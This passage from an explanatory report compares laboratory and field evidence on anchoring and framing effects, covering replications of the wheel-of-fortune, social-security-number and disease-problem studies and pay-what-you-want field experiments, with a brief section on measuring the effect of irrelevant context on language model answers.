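# Irrelevant context in human judgement and language model outputs: laboratory results compared with real settings

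## Anchors, frames and what it means for an effect to shrink

An anchor is a number that a person encounters before making a numerical judgement, and the anchoring effect is the shift of that judgement towards the number. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options or outcomes differently. Psychologists first showed both effects with short questionnaires. Researchers have since looked for them in shops, courtrooms and workplaces, and more recently in the output of language models. The effects are often large in the laboratory, but it is harder to establish how much of them remains when people make decisions for their own reasons.

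The standard demonstration of anchoring uses a wheel of fortune. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described how participants watched the wheel stop at a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The group that got 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and the group that got 65 gave 45. So a difference of 55 points on a wheel that everyone had watched spin moved the median by 20. The starting number can also come from a person's own half-finished sum. High school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while students who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8 gave 512. (The answer is 40,320.)

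The usual example of framing is the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read the same problem described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although it was the same programme. Each student saw only one version, so no student gave inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of these students would have chosen the certain option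 when the problem described lives saved and the gamble when it described deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point set by the wording, and that each further unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. Leaving aside their adjustment for probabilities, saving 200 lives is then worth more than a third as much as saving 600, so the sure thing looks better than the gamble. When the outcomes are described as deaths, losing 400 lives hurts more than two thirds as much as losing 600, so the gamble looks better.

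### When following the number is not a mistake

Irrelevant context is information that should not change the answer, given the task, so whether a number is irrelevant depends on the task. A number spun on a wheel is irrelevant to a question about the United Nations, but the list price of a house is relevant to its value because somebody who had seen the house chose the figure. A suggested donation gives a museum visitor some idea of what the museum needs or what other people pay. People whose answers move towards numbers like these may be learning from them, so a shift towards a list price does not prove bias.

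This is why laboratory researchers like random anchors. In *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, Harris and Speekenbrink (2016) had participants start and stop a random number generator before guessing the height of a giraffe, so that nobody could take the number for a hint from the experimenter. In another of their experiments, the anchor was the minimum payment on a mock credit card bill. They concede that this number is "clearly not entirely irrelevant to the decision at hand" and suspect that its relevance helps to produce the effect. If so, the effects of random anchors and minimum payments are partly different phenomena, and the size of one is a poor guide to the size of the other.

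Frames have the same problem, because a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can still tell the listener something. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, propose a stricter test called information equivalence. Two frames pass only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker chose. They also present evidence that speakers tend to describe whatever has increased relative to a reference point. Someone who calls a glass half full has probably watched it fill, so a listener who draws that inference is behaving sensibly.

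Some framing results are hard to explain as reasonable inferences about the speaker. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman also asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular pair, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain with the risky loss, which combine to give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss, which give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are ten dollars better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one.

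### From the questionnaire to the field

Suppose a museum wants to know whether printing a suggested donation of £10 at the entrance raises what visitors give. The cheapest study is a hypothetical survey, in which people online imagine a visit and half of them see the suggestion. The researcher can try any figure from £1 to £500, and learns what people say they would do. In an incentivised laboratory task, participants receive £20, give what they like to the museum and keep the rest. Their donations cost them money, although the researcher gave them that money only minutes earlier. This report counts both as laboratory studies because the researcher creates the task.

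A field experiment is a randomised comparison made where people already take the decision for their own reasons. The museum might put the sign up on randomly chosen days and count the takings. If visitors don't know that a study is going on, economists call it a natural field experiment. A field experiment shows how the sign affects real giving at this museum, but the museum is unlikely to agree to suggest £500. The last kind of evidence is the observational record, in this case the takings before and after the museum introduced the sign permanently. Such a record can cover every visitor for years. But the timing of the sign wasn't randomised, so if it went up in the month a popular exhibition opened, its effect is difficult to separate from the exhibition's.

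The economists Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, warned against treating the field as a less controlled laboratory, since the laboratory's control may itself be artificial to the person doing the task. Two decades later List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, wrote the gap between the two estimates as a sum:

laboratory effect − field effect = population + environment + awareness + participation

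The population term arises because students differ from museum visitors, and the environment term because a form on a screen differs from an entrance hall. The participation term arises because people who volunteer for studies differ from people who don't. For awareness, List uses a model in which a person maximises (1 − ψ)π + ψM. Here π is the material payoff, M is the moral or social value of the act (including how it looks to others), and ψ is the weight on M, which rises when the person knows that a scientist is watching. Intermediate designs remove some of the terms. Giving the laboratory task to real visitors removes the population term, and studying real visitors at the real entrance, with their knowledge, removes the environment term as well.

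The sum separates the terms but doesn't predict how large each will be. The terms can have opposite signs, so a laboratory figure may match the field figure because two errors cancel. Results from a natural field experiment may not hold in other places or times either. List points out that a retailer's experiment on customers in Atlanta in 2026 doesn't establish what customers in Phoenix will do in 2030.

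### What d measures

To compare a shift in pounds with a shift in percentages, researchers convert both to standardised effect sizes. A standardised effect size is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the answers. It is written as d, as g with a small-sample correction, or as a number of standard deviations (SD).

Suppose laboratory participants who see the museum's suggestion give £8 on average, and the others give £6. If the standard deviation is £4, then d = (8 − 6) / 4 = 0.5. The museum then runs its field experiment and gets the same averages. Real visitors differ more in age and income, so the standard deviation is £10 and d = 0.2. The standardised effect has shrunk by more than half, but the museum still collects an extra £2 per visitor.

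This happened in Harris and Speekenbrink's experiments on guesses about giraffes, where the larger percentage shift had the smaller d. People who first estimated an elephant's weight in pounds put the giraffe's weight at 1,488 lbs on average, against 1,131 lbs for people who had not considered an elephant first. That is a rise of nearly a third, with d = 0.34. In a second experiment, people who had first thought about a wolf's weight put the giraffe's height at 16.5 feet instead of 19.8, a fall of only 17%, yet d was 0.43. (Both d values come from the logarithms of the guesses.) The d for weight is smaller because people disagree more about a giraffe's weight than about its height. Comparing a laboratory d with a field d therefore requires the raw numbers too.

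### Why a field effect may be smaller

Sometimes the laboratory estimate was too high to begin with. Publication bias, the tendency of significant results to be published more often than null results, inflates the average published effect even when no one has cheated. If the true effect is d = 0.2 and a study has 50 people per group, the observed d must be about 0.4 to reach significance at the usual 5% level. If journals print only significant studies, every printed estimate in the expected direction is therefore at least about twice the true effect.

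*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. In a subsample of 200 papers, 90% of the claims extracted were statistically significant, which would be unlikely if the literature reported its failures. Part of the fall in correlation is regression to the mean. Tversky and Kahneman explained in 1974 that the ten schoolchildren who do best on one version of a test will, on average, do somewhat worse on another.

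Anchoring and framing replicate better than most effects. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 effects at 36 sites with over 6,000 participants. The framing effect in the disease problem was d = 0.60, down from 1.13 in the original study but still clear. Anchoring effects ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 across four questions, larger than the original 0.93, though that figure came from a different design and is only roughly comparable. Results differed little between participants in a laboratory and those at home. This is limited evidence about real settings, because everyone answered the same questions in a web browser, with nothing at stake in either place.

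The effect ranged from 1.17 for the distance between San Francisco and New York to 2.42 for the number of babies born in the United States each day, so the choice of question alone doubled it. Monin and Oppenheimer concluded in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* that researchers should use several versions of their material to get realistic effect sizes. Researchers also tend to pick extreme anchors. For the random-number experiment, Harris and Speekenbrink chose one number below the 5th percentile of what people guess unprompted and another above the 95th. This is a percentile gap (the distance between two anchors, measured in percentile ranks of the answers people give) of more than 90 points. A museum that suggests a donation has good reason to choose an amount closer to what visitors pay.

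The evidence on whether real stakes shrink these effects is mixed. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the wheel's effect in 1974, and people made much the same choices in the double gamble when they played a version of it for money. However, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, links both incentives and random anchors to smaller or null effects.

Experience probably matters as well, because someone who visits museums every month already has a figure in mind. Klein and colleagues suspect that differences in knowledge, such as knowing how high Mount Everest is, explain some of the variation in anchoring between their sites. Real settings also supply information that competes with the anchor. A museum visitor knows the price of the last museum, what the couple in front just paid and how much cash she has, whereas a laboratory participant has only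 one number to go on. But the effect could also be larger in the field, because a museum's own suggestion deserves more trust than a number from a wheel.

Later behaviour can cancel out a real shift in an earlier choice. The visitor who gives £10 at the door may walk past the collection box on the way out, or give less next year. A study that measures only the donation at the door would record a success. In this case, the first donation changed as much as expected from the laboratory results, but the total given stayed the same.

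### The same steps for language models

A language model responds to a written input called a prompt. The closest equivalent to a questionnaire item is a prompt with an arbitrary number or an irrelevant sentence added. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and it corresponds to the laboratory because people wrote the questions for testing. Deployment is the use of a model by real users or inside a working product. Logs of deployed systems correspond to observational data, and a randomised change to a live product corresponds to a field experiment. List's awareness term is similar to evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested.

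The effect size d, which divides a shift by the standard deviation, is a poor way to compare people with models. In a human study the spread comes mostly from differences between people, whereas one model that answers the same question fifty times may give only 49, 50 or 51. If the standard deviation is 1, a shift of 2 gives d = 2, which is more than three times the replicated disease effect, even though no user would notice the change. Shifts in the original units, or in percentage points of accuracy, allow a better comparison.

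The question of whether a benchmark predicts deployment can mean several things, including whether it gets the average size of an effect right and whether it ranks models correctly. Suppose irrelevant text lowers model A's accuracy by 6 points on a benchmark and model B's by 3. If irrelevant text in real use lowers accuracy by 2 points for A and 1 point for B, the benchmark overstated the average loss threefold but ranked the models correctly, which is all that a buyer choosing between them needed. If the losses in real use are instead 3 points for A and 6 for B, the benchmark got the average right but the ranking wrong.

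The average effect of irrelevant text does not show which individual answers it changes. A model can score 80 out of 100 both with and without the added text while ten answers go from right to wrong and ten go from wrong to right. The average shift is zero, but one user in five gets a different answer because of the irrelevant text. Human studies can rarely measure this, because a person who has read one version of the disease problem remembers it when reading the second. With a model, the researcher can send the two versions as separate prompts, so that neither contains any trace of the other. She also has to send the plain version several times, since many models choose their words partly at random and some answers will change even without the added text.

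## Random numbers and the value of goods

A number from a wheel of fortune can shift people's guesses about a fact they don't know. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported that a random number can also change what people will pay for an ordinary product. This is more surprising, because economists' theory of demand assumes that buyers know roughly what such products are worth to them. Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success.

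The participants were 55 MBA students in a class. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their US social security number as a price, so that a number ending in 23 became $23. The researchers showed the class six products: a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball, a design book, a box of Belgian chocolates, an average wine and a rare one. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at the price they had written down, then stated the most they would pay.

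The second answer could cost them money. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, the experimenter draws a price at random. Anyone who bid more than that price buys the product at the drawn price, and anyone who bid less buys nothing. Bidders therefore do best by stating the most they would really pay. Suppose the keyboard is worth $30 to a student. If she bids $50 and the draw is $40, she overpays by $10. If she bids $20 and the draw is $25, she misses the chance to buy it for $5 less than it is worth to her.

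The bids still rose with the social security numbers. The fifth of students with the highest numbers bid $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest numbers bid $16. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports that the top fifth bid between 2.2 and 3.45 times as much as the bottom fifth on every product, and that the correlations between number and bid ran from 0.32 to 0.52. The students' bids for the six products still looked sensible relative to each other, which is why the original study's title calls the arbitrariness coherent. But there were only 55 students, so the average for each fifth comes from about 11 bids.

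Ariely and his colleagues found the same pattern when they paid people to listen to an annoying sound. They first asked whether participants would do it for 10 cents, or for 50 cents, and the amount affected how much participants later demanded. The effect also appeared in an auction in which the three lowest bidders had to listen and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid.

### The replications

Fudenberg and colleagues ran their version in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, with numbers from 0 to 99 that students generated on a computer. In the first experiment, 79 students imagined that they already owned each product and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. Only the financial calculator showed a significant effect, with an average asking price of $10.23 among students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth and $31.92 among those in the highest. In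 the second experiment, 78 students made bids to buy, as in the original, and no product showed a significant effect. The average bid for the calculator fell from $15.05 in the lowest fifth to $9.81 in the highest, and the average bid for a keyboard was $30.70 in the lowest fifth and $28.31 in the highest. Leaving out the explanation of the random-price procedure in a third experiment made no difference, and in a fourth they found no anchoring in the prices people put on lotteries.

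Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the annoying-sound experiment and did not reproduce its result either. However, a Swedish study of 116 students by Bergman and colleagues (2010), which again used social security digits, found significant anchoring for five of six products.

These studies differ in how random the number looked. Neither a computer's random number nor a social security number has anything to do with a keyboard, but in two experiments by Chapman and Johnson, 34% and 15% of participants said they considered their social security number informative. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) made the randomness obvious in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*. Each of their 316 participants in Amsterdam set a price by rolling a ten-sided die twice in front of the experimenter, so a six and then a four meant €6.40. The participants,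 who had just received a bottle of wine, said whether they would sell it at that price and then stated the lowest price they would accept.

The fifth with the highest rolls asked for €6.74 on average and the fifth with the lowest asked for €6.29, a difference that chance easily explains. Each extra euro on the dice raised the asking price by about 2 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from −10 to +14 cents. In the 2003 study, the fifth with the highest numbers bid $27.90 for the average wine and the fifth with the lowest bid less than a third of that. If the digits were evenly spread, the numbers in these two groups were about $80 apart, so each extra dollar added roughly 23 cents or more to the bid. The Amsterdam interval excludes an effect of that size, although the Amsterdam participants were selling and the MBA students were buying.

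Ioannidis and his colleagues had planned to test whether trading would reduce the anchoring effect, but they found no anchoring effect in the first place. Their participants traded the wine in groups of two or eight and then stated their lowest price again. Prices within each group had moved closer together, and other traders' behaviour had more influence in the larger groups. So what other people would pay for the same bottle influenced how much participants valued the wine, but the dice did not.

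Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why the replications had produced different results. In three experiments with 392 American undergraduates, they compared social security digits with random numbers and a classroom with a laboratory, changed the cover story, and gave some people a different number for each product. They found anchoring throughout, with an effect near the middle of the range of earlier results. None of the procedural differences explained why some teams had found anchoring and others had not.

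All of these studies took place in laboratories or classrooms. *Field Experiments on Anchoring of Economic Valuations* (Alevy, Landry and List, 2011) tested anchoring on people trading peanuts and sports cards for real money. Yoon and colleagues describe the effects in that study as weak or null.

The table puts these results on one scale. Most of the figures come from *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides. It uses the correlation r between the anchor and the valuation, transformed into z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which is almost equal to r when r is small. The 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of participants, and the numbers marked "about" are calculated from the width of this interval. The figure for the Amsterdam experiment is calculated from the test statistic of its regression.

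| Study | What people valued | Participants | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, first experiment | Six products | 55 | 0.52 | 0.25 to 0.79 |
| Bergman and colleagues | Six products | 116 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.47 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, four experiments | Products, lotteries | about 80 to 105 each | −0.14 to 0.06 | each about ±0.2 |
| Maniadis and colleagues | Annoying sounds | about 75 | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.36 |
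| Yoon and colleagues, early version | Products | about 160 | 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.42 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | Wine | 316 | 0.02 | −0.09 to 0.13 |
| Alevy and colleagues, first entry | Peanuts or sports cards | about 120 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.25 |
| Alevy and colleagues, second entry | Peanuts or sports cards | about 65 | −0.09 | −0.34 to 0.15 |

The failed replication with annoying sounds is still compatible with the Swedish result, because its interval contains both that result and zero. The Amsterdam result is harder to reconcile with the positive ones, because the upper end of its interval is well below 0.27. None of the later results in the table is close to the original 0.52. Together, the results suggest that an arbitrary number sometimes changes valuations, by perhaps half as much as in the first experiment, and sometimes has no effect.

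### Two meta-analyses and the question of incentives

The average across all kinds of judgement is much larger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* puts the difference between high and low anchors at g = 0.825 (95% interval 0.765 to 0.884), based on 1,280 of its 2,601 effect sizes. The effect stays large after corrections for publication bias. But about 94% of the variation between results is not due to chance, so 0.825 is an average over very different situations. The meta-analysis reports weaker effects for random numbers and incentives, and smaller or null effects for incidental anchors, which are numbers people come across without having to compare anything with them.

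The result for incentives fits the idea that anchoring is weaker outside the laboratory. People spending their own money have a reason to get the value right, so they should resist an irrelevant number better than people filling in a questionnaire.

Li and colleagues seem to show the opposite. They collected 53 studies from 24 articles on how much people would pay for something or accept for it. The average correlation was 0.267, or a d of roughly 0.55. It was 0.204 in laboratory experiments, 0.305 in classroom experiments and 0.312 in field experiments, and financial incentives made no discernible difference. They conclude that anchoring is likely to matter for important economic decisions outside the laboratory.

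That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as non-laboratory. Of the 32 studies in this group, 17 took place in classrooms, where a researcher still creates the task. The other 15 include a survey by Green and colleagues (1998), who asked people whether they would pay a given amount for public goods, such as saving 50,000 seabirds from oil spills, and then asked for the most they would pay. Nobody had to pay. Li and colleagues call this result an extreme outlier (z = 1.31, more than twice that of the original keyboard experiment), and without it the average for field experiments drops from 0.312 to 0.235. The laboratory average is 0.204, and both intervals are more than 0.14 wide, so the remaining difference is small relative to the uncertainty.

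Their regression analysis provides no stronger evidence. It estimates the contribution of each design feature while holding the others constant, and in the fullest version the field coefficient is 0.205 with a standard error of 0.251. The coefficient becomes clearly significant only when they stop adjusting for whether the participants were students or the general public. Field studies rarely use students, so the analysis can't easily separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the participants.

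Li and colleagues included only studies that elicited a stated maximum or minimum price, which excluded research on the quantities that shoppers buy and the pay-what-you-want experiments. Few people state their maximum price in ordinary life, where they see a price and either buy or don't. Their category therefore provides little evidence about field experiments in the strict sense. The clearest pattern in their data is that the average correlation was higher for numbers with some relevance to the product, such as the price another buyer had supposedly paid (0.415), than for explicitly random numbers (0.205).

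The meta-analyses disagree about incentives partly because they cover different kinds of questions. Researchers can pay people for accurate estimates of the length of the Mississippi, but there is no right answer to what a bottle of wine is worth to someone, so the random-price procedure rewards only honesty. A person who sincerely feels, after thinking about $90, that the wine is worth $40 loses nothing by saying so, and there is no obvious reason why rewarding honesty should remove the influence of the $90 figure on that valuation.

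But the two data sets may not disagree. In Li and colleagues' simple averages, the correlation falls from 0.307 without incentives to 0.240 when some participants' choices counted for real, and to 0.163 when every participant had at least one decision that counted. Their regression found no reliable difference, but only eight studies were in the last group. In the fullest model, the estimate for full incentives is −0.064 with a standard error of 0.110. That is compatible with a fall of more than 0.25 or a small rise, so "no discernible effect" here means that the data can't settle whether incentives weaken the correlation.

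Comparing studies that paid people with studies that didn't is a weak way to test the effect of incentives, because the two groups of studies differ in other ways. Experimental economists, for example, insist on payment and also like transparently random numbers. A better test assigns incentives at random within one study. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* did this with 1,968 participants in a preregistered design, with the analysis fixed in advance, and found that incentives had little or no effect. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the large meta-analysis, found that incentives went with weaker anchoring across the literature but did not weaken it in the researchers' own experiment. This suggests that much of the difference across the literature comes from other features of the studies. If so, money at stake isn't a good reason to expect less anchoring in the field,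 though the incentives in such experiments are small compared with the price of a house.

### Numbers in the background

People see many numbers in shops and on streets without being asked to compare them with anything. Anchoring would be widespread if these incidental numbers worked as well as the yes-or-no question. In one experiment in Li and colleagues' collection, people said what they would pay for an average meal at a restaurant called Studio 17 or Studio 97. Across the six studies whose anchors were on a different scale or dimension from the valuation, including the one with the restaurant names, the average correlation was only 0.141, with an interval that just included zero.

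The best evidence from real transactions comes from classic car auctions. In data on 1,477 sales, a higher price for one car went with a higher price for the next. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, converts this to d = 0.2 and considers it consistent with a literature in which incidental anchors have fairly small effects. The blog points out that the previous price is at the centre of bidders' attention and is related to cars. Bidders may also learn from it how much others in the room can spend, so some of the effect could be sensible inference. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a restaurant's name affects what diners spend.

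### Why numbers pull, and when they should pull harder

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for anchoring, which make different predictions about real markets. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is insufficient adjustment. Suppose a buyer is asked whether she would pay $90 for a keyboard. She decides that this is too much and works down until she reaches a price that seems acceptable, say $45. If she is asked about $5 instead, she works up and stops at $25. Each time she stops at the end of her plausible range nearest the anchor, so the anchoring effect is the width of that range. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested whether people with less time to adjust end up closer to the anchor, as they should if this explanation is right. They could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants.

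Under selective recall, by contrast, the buyer thinks of the keyboard's good points while considering whether it might be worth $90, and these are still in her mind when she bids. Chapman and Johnson proposed that an anchor makes the features it shares with the product easier to think of and the other features harder. The number would then temporarily change her opinion of the keyboard, so it should affect whether she buys it as well as the price she states.

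According to the scale distortion theory, her opinion stays the same and only her use of numbers changes. After she thinks about $90, $40 seems small, so she needs a higher figure to express the same liking. A choice that involves no numbers, such as picking the keyboard over a mouse, should then show no anchoring. The theory also implies that making other judgements on the same scale should remove the distortion. Bahník (2021) tested this in *Anchoring Without Scale Distortion* by putting several other comparisons between the anchor question and the final estimate. He concluded that anchoring can occur without scale distortion.

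The metastudy's results fit insufficient adjustment better than selective recall, despite the failed timing prediction. Cognitive load and more extreme anchors increased the effect, while people who felt they knew more about the subject showed less of it. No single account is established, but the result on uncertainty is the most useful for predicting when field effects should be large, and it doesn't require choosing between the accounts.

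*Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2021) distinguishes bias towards an anchor from noise, the spread of values a person finds plausible. An anchoring effect requires the bias, but the noise determines how large the effect is. Lee and Morewedge varied the noise by varying magnitude, since people's sense of a quantity becomes less precise as the quantity grows. In 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, anchoring effects increased with magnitude, both for estimates of the number of dots in an image and for the highest prices people would pay for doughnuts and hotels.

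Suppose an anchor pulls everybody a quarter of the way across their plausible range. Someone who buys coffee daily and considers anything from £3 to £4 reasonable moves by 25p. Someone who has never booked a hotel in Tokyo and considers anything from £80 to £280 reasonable moves by £50. The bias is the same in both cases. (If people's answers also spread out in proportion to their uncertainty, d is the same for both.)

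Field effects should therefore be small for things that people buy often at familiar prices, which fits the results for wine in Amsterdam and for peanuts. They should be large for things that people have never had to price, and the seabirds are an extreme case. But this applies only if the number creates some bias to begin with. The Los Angeles students differed widely in what they would pay for a keyboard, so an anchor could have shifted their valuations, but the random number had no effect.

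Yoon and colleagues also found that anchoring was stronger when the percentile gap between the anchors was larger. In Los Angeles, the average bid for a box of chocolates was $4.73, so students who drew 40 and 90 both started from prices that hardly anybody would pay, and their anchors were almost identical in percentile terms. A random number between 0 and 99 is therefore a much better test of anchoring for a $50 keyboard than for chocolates.

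The evidence that familiarity protects buyers is weaker than this account suggests. Yoon and colleagues asked some participants, before they bid, to think about what they had spent on similar products, and anchoring remained significant. Bavolár and colleagues (2017) found that experience with a product did not change the effect, whereas a more relevant anchor increased it. Remembering one past purchase may not narrow a person's range of plausible prices by much, and someone who trades sports cards every week knows far more prices. Still, on present evidence, the relevance of the number is a safer basis for predicting anchoring in a real market than the buyer's experience.

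## Suggested amounts when customers choose the price

Some shops and museums let customers pay what they want and suggest an amount. This suggestion is more relevant than a roll of the dice, so it should have more influence, judging by the evidence from valuations. Jung, Perfecto and Nelson (2016), in *Anchoring in payment*, tested suggested amounts in 16 field studies, with 21,997 participants spending their own money, and in four surveys, in which 3,174 people imagined similar purchases. A few amounts had large effects in the field, but in most studies the amount made no reliable difference.

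### A doughnut stand and an online shop

The researchers set up their own doughnut stand on the Berkeley campus. They also worked with two museums and with online shops that sold bundles of e-books, films and games.

One of these shops let customers use a slider to divide their payment between the shop and the authors. The slider's default position, which stood unless the customer changed it, was randomly set to give the authors about 50% or about 90%. Customers gave the authors 61.6% on average when the slider started low and 89.2% when it started high. This difference (d = 2.35) is almost three times the average anchoring effect in the literature. But customers paid the same total whatever the split, and two thirds of them left the slider where it was. Among those who moved it, the averages were 73.7% and 85.7% (d = 0.85). This smaller figure probably understates the effect, because it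 leaves out everyone who was content with the default.

Customers at the doughnut stand had to pay but could choose their own price. One version of the sign mentioned no amount, and the other two also offered a fixed price, either $0.25 or $1.75. The researchers switched between the versions in random order after every 200 passers-by. Customers paid $0.66 on average with no amount suggested, $0.44 with the low amount and $1.04 with the high one. The difference between the low and high amounts, d = 1.08, is as large as many laboratory results.

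The signs also changed who bought. About 2.6% of passers-by bought a doughnut when the sign mentioned $0.25, 1.6% when it mentioned no amount and 0.6% when it mentioned $1.75. Multiplying these rates by the average payments gives takings of roughly $11 per thousand passers-by for each of the first two signs and $6 for the third. So the $1.75 sign more than doubled the average payment compared with the $0.25 sign, but it roughly halved the takings. (The stand also gave away four times as many doughnuts under the cheap sign.)

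The high sign may therefore have only driven away people who would have paid little. To check, Jung and her colleagues hid the amount from some customers until they came up to buy, then had them draw one of the three offers from a box. The amounts affected these customers' payments in much the same way, so the anchoring effect at the stand was real.

### The percentile gap

The online bundles gave less consistent results. In one promotion with 3,978 customers, the minimum price was $3, and customers who paid more than $10 received extra items. The payment slider started at $8, $20 or $50, and customers paid an average of $8.88, $9.89 and $9.88 respectively. The average payment was about a dollar higher with the $20 default than with the $8 default, but the $50 default did not increase it further.

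Jung and colleagues attribute this to where the defaults fall among the amounts that customers pay. In this promotion, $20 was at the 99th percentile of payments and $50 at the 100th, so almost nobody would have paid either amount. The $8 default was more than 50 percentile points below $20.

The field studies of payments showed the same pattern. Anchoring effects were not significant when the suggested amounts were less than 50 percentile points apart, but were significant for six of the seven larger gaps. In one study of 3,214 customers, for example, raising the default from $12 to $15, a gap of 10 points, increased payments little, if at all. Customers paid an average of $8.80 with the lower default and $8.88 with the higher one, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −25 to +41 cents.

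A seller can't easily apply this rule in advance. For another promotion, the researchers chose defaults of $2, $5, $9 and $12 because average payments in similar sales had been between $4 and $6, but this time the averages were between $9 and $12. The three lowest defaults turned out to be within three percentile points of each other, and even $2 and $12 were only about 31 points apart. Customers paid $11.48 on average with the $2 default and $11.29 with the $12 default.

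The 50-point threshold is not established, because the researchers noticed it after collecting the data and it rests on a small number of large gaps. The calculation also depends on whether people who pay nothing count. At the children's museum where the researchers tested suggested donations of $0.50, $1 and $2, about 66% of visitors usually gave nothing. If these visitors count, every suggestion was at about the 66th percentile or higher, so no two suggestions could be more than about 34 points apart. The museum study found no effect of the suggestions, as the rule predicts. But if nonpayers count, no two positive suggestions could be 50 points apart at any museum where most visitors give nothing.

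### Relevant and precise numbers

Laboratory research suggests several ways to make an anchor stronger, and the researchers tried them on real customers. In the valuation studies, the price another buyer had supposedly paid had more influence than a random number. The online shop therefore told some customers that the previous customer had paid $8 and told others $12. The first group paid $11.10 on average, and the second paid $11.17.

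In another study, half of the customers saw the average of the last five payments, which ranged from $4.40 to $18.00 over the promotion. The correlation between the average a customer saw and what that customer paid was 0.005. The researchers also recorded the average that the other half would have seen, in case people who shop at certain times of day pay more, but this did not change the conclusion.

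Precise suggested amounts did no better. In a study of 714 customers, people paid an average of $12.31 when the default was $19.99 and $10.52 when it was $20.01, a significant difference but opposite to the predicted direction. When the researchers repeated the study with 4,110 purchases, the averages were $10.39 and $10.60, and the difference was not significant.

Customers may discount a suggestion because they know that the seller wants more money. Some laboratory evidence supports this. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found that people's willingness to accept a default depends on how closely their interests match those of whoever set it. Jung and her colleagues tried to avoid the problem at the Cartoon Art Museum in San Francisco by telling visitors that the museum would accept at most $10, $50 or $100, which nobody could take as a request to pay more. Effects appeared in some months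 but not others, and the combined data showed no consistent anchoring. So distrust of the seller is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Low amounts and high amounts

Jung and her colleagues also conclude that low anchors influence payments more than high ones. They argue that customers don't want to look stingy, and a low suggestion makes a small payment seem acceptable. A very high suggestion gives them no comparable reason to pay more, and may annoy them.

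The evidence comes mainly from the Cartoon Art Museum, where staff offered each group of visitors one of four options on pay-what-you-want days. Visitors paid $3.24 on average when staff mentioned no amount. The average fell by 77 cents, to $2.47, when staff said visitors could pay one cent or what they wanted, and rose by 23 cents, to $3.47, when staff named $5 instead of one cent.

These figures don't establish the asymmetry on their own. The 95% interval runs from about 10 cents to $1.45 for the reduction and from about −50 cents to $1 for the increase, so the two effects could easily be the same size. The pattern was reversed at the doughnut stand, where the $1.75 sign raised the average payment by 38 cents and the $0.25 sign lowered it by only 22 cents. The studies do show that very high suggested amounts can fail to raise payments. In a separate study at the stand, people paid an average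 of $0.84 when a sign offered doughnuts for "$3 or Pay What You Want", which was not significantly different from the $0.72 average with no suggested amount.

The effects of suggesting a low amount depend on the organisation. Jung told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Suggesting Low Gift Amounts Can Drag Down Fundraising Results, Study Finds*, that a low amount may suit a charity that wants to attract as many new donors as possible. Her co-author Nelson was more cautious, calling the benefits "fairly mild". At the doughnut stand, the extra customers made up for the lower payments, but the museum's visitors had already arrived when they heard the amount, so a low one could only reduce what they paid.

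### The same offers in a survey

Most of these field results are null, possibly because the studies were badly designed. To check, the researchers showed the same signs and bundles to people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The participants said what they would pay but bought nothing.

| Amounts shown | Average payment in the field | Average answer in the survey |
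|---|---|---|
| Doughnut, $0.25 or $1.75 | $0.44 and $1.04 | $0.39 and $1.09 |
| Media bundle, default $3 or $9 | $6.59 and $7.79 | $5.10 and $5.99 |
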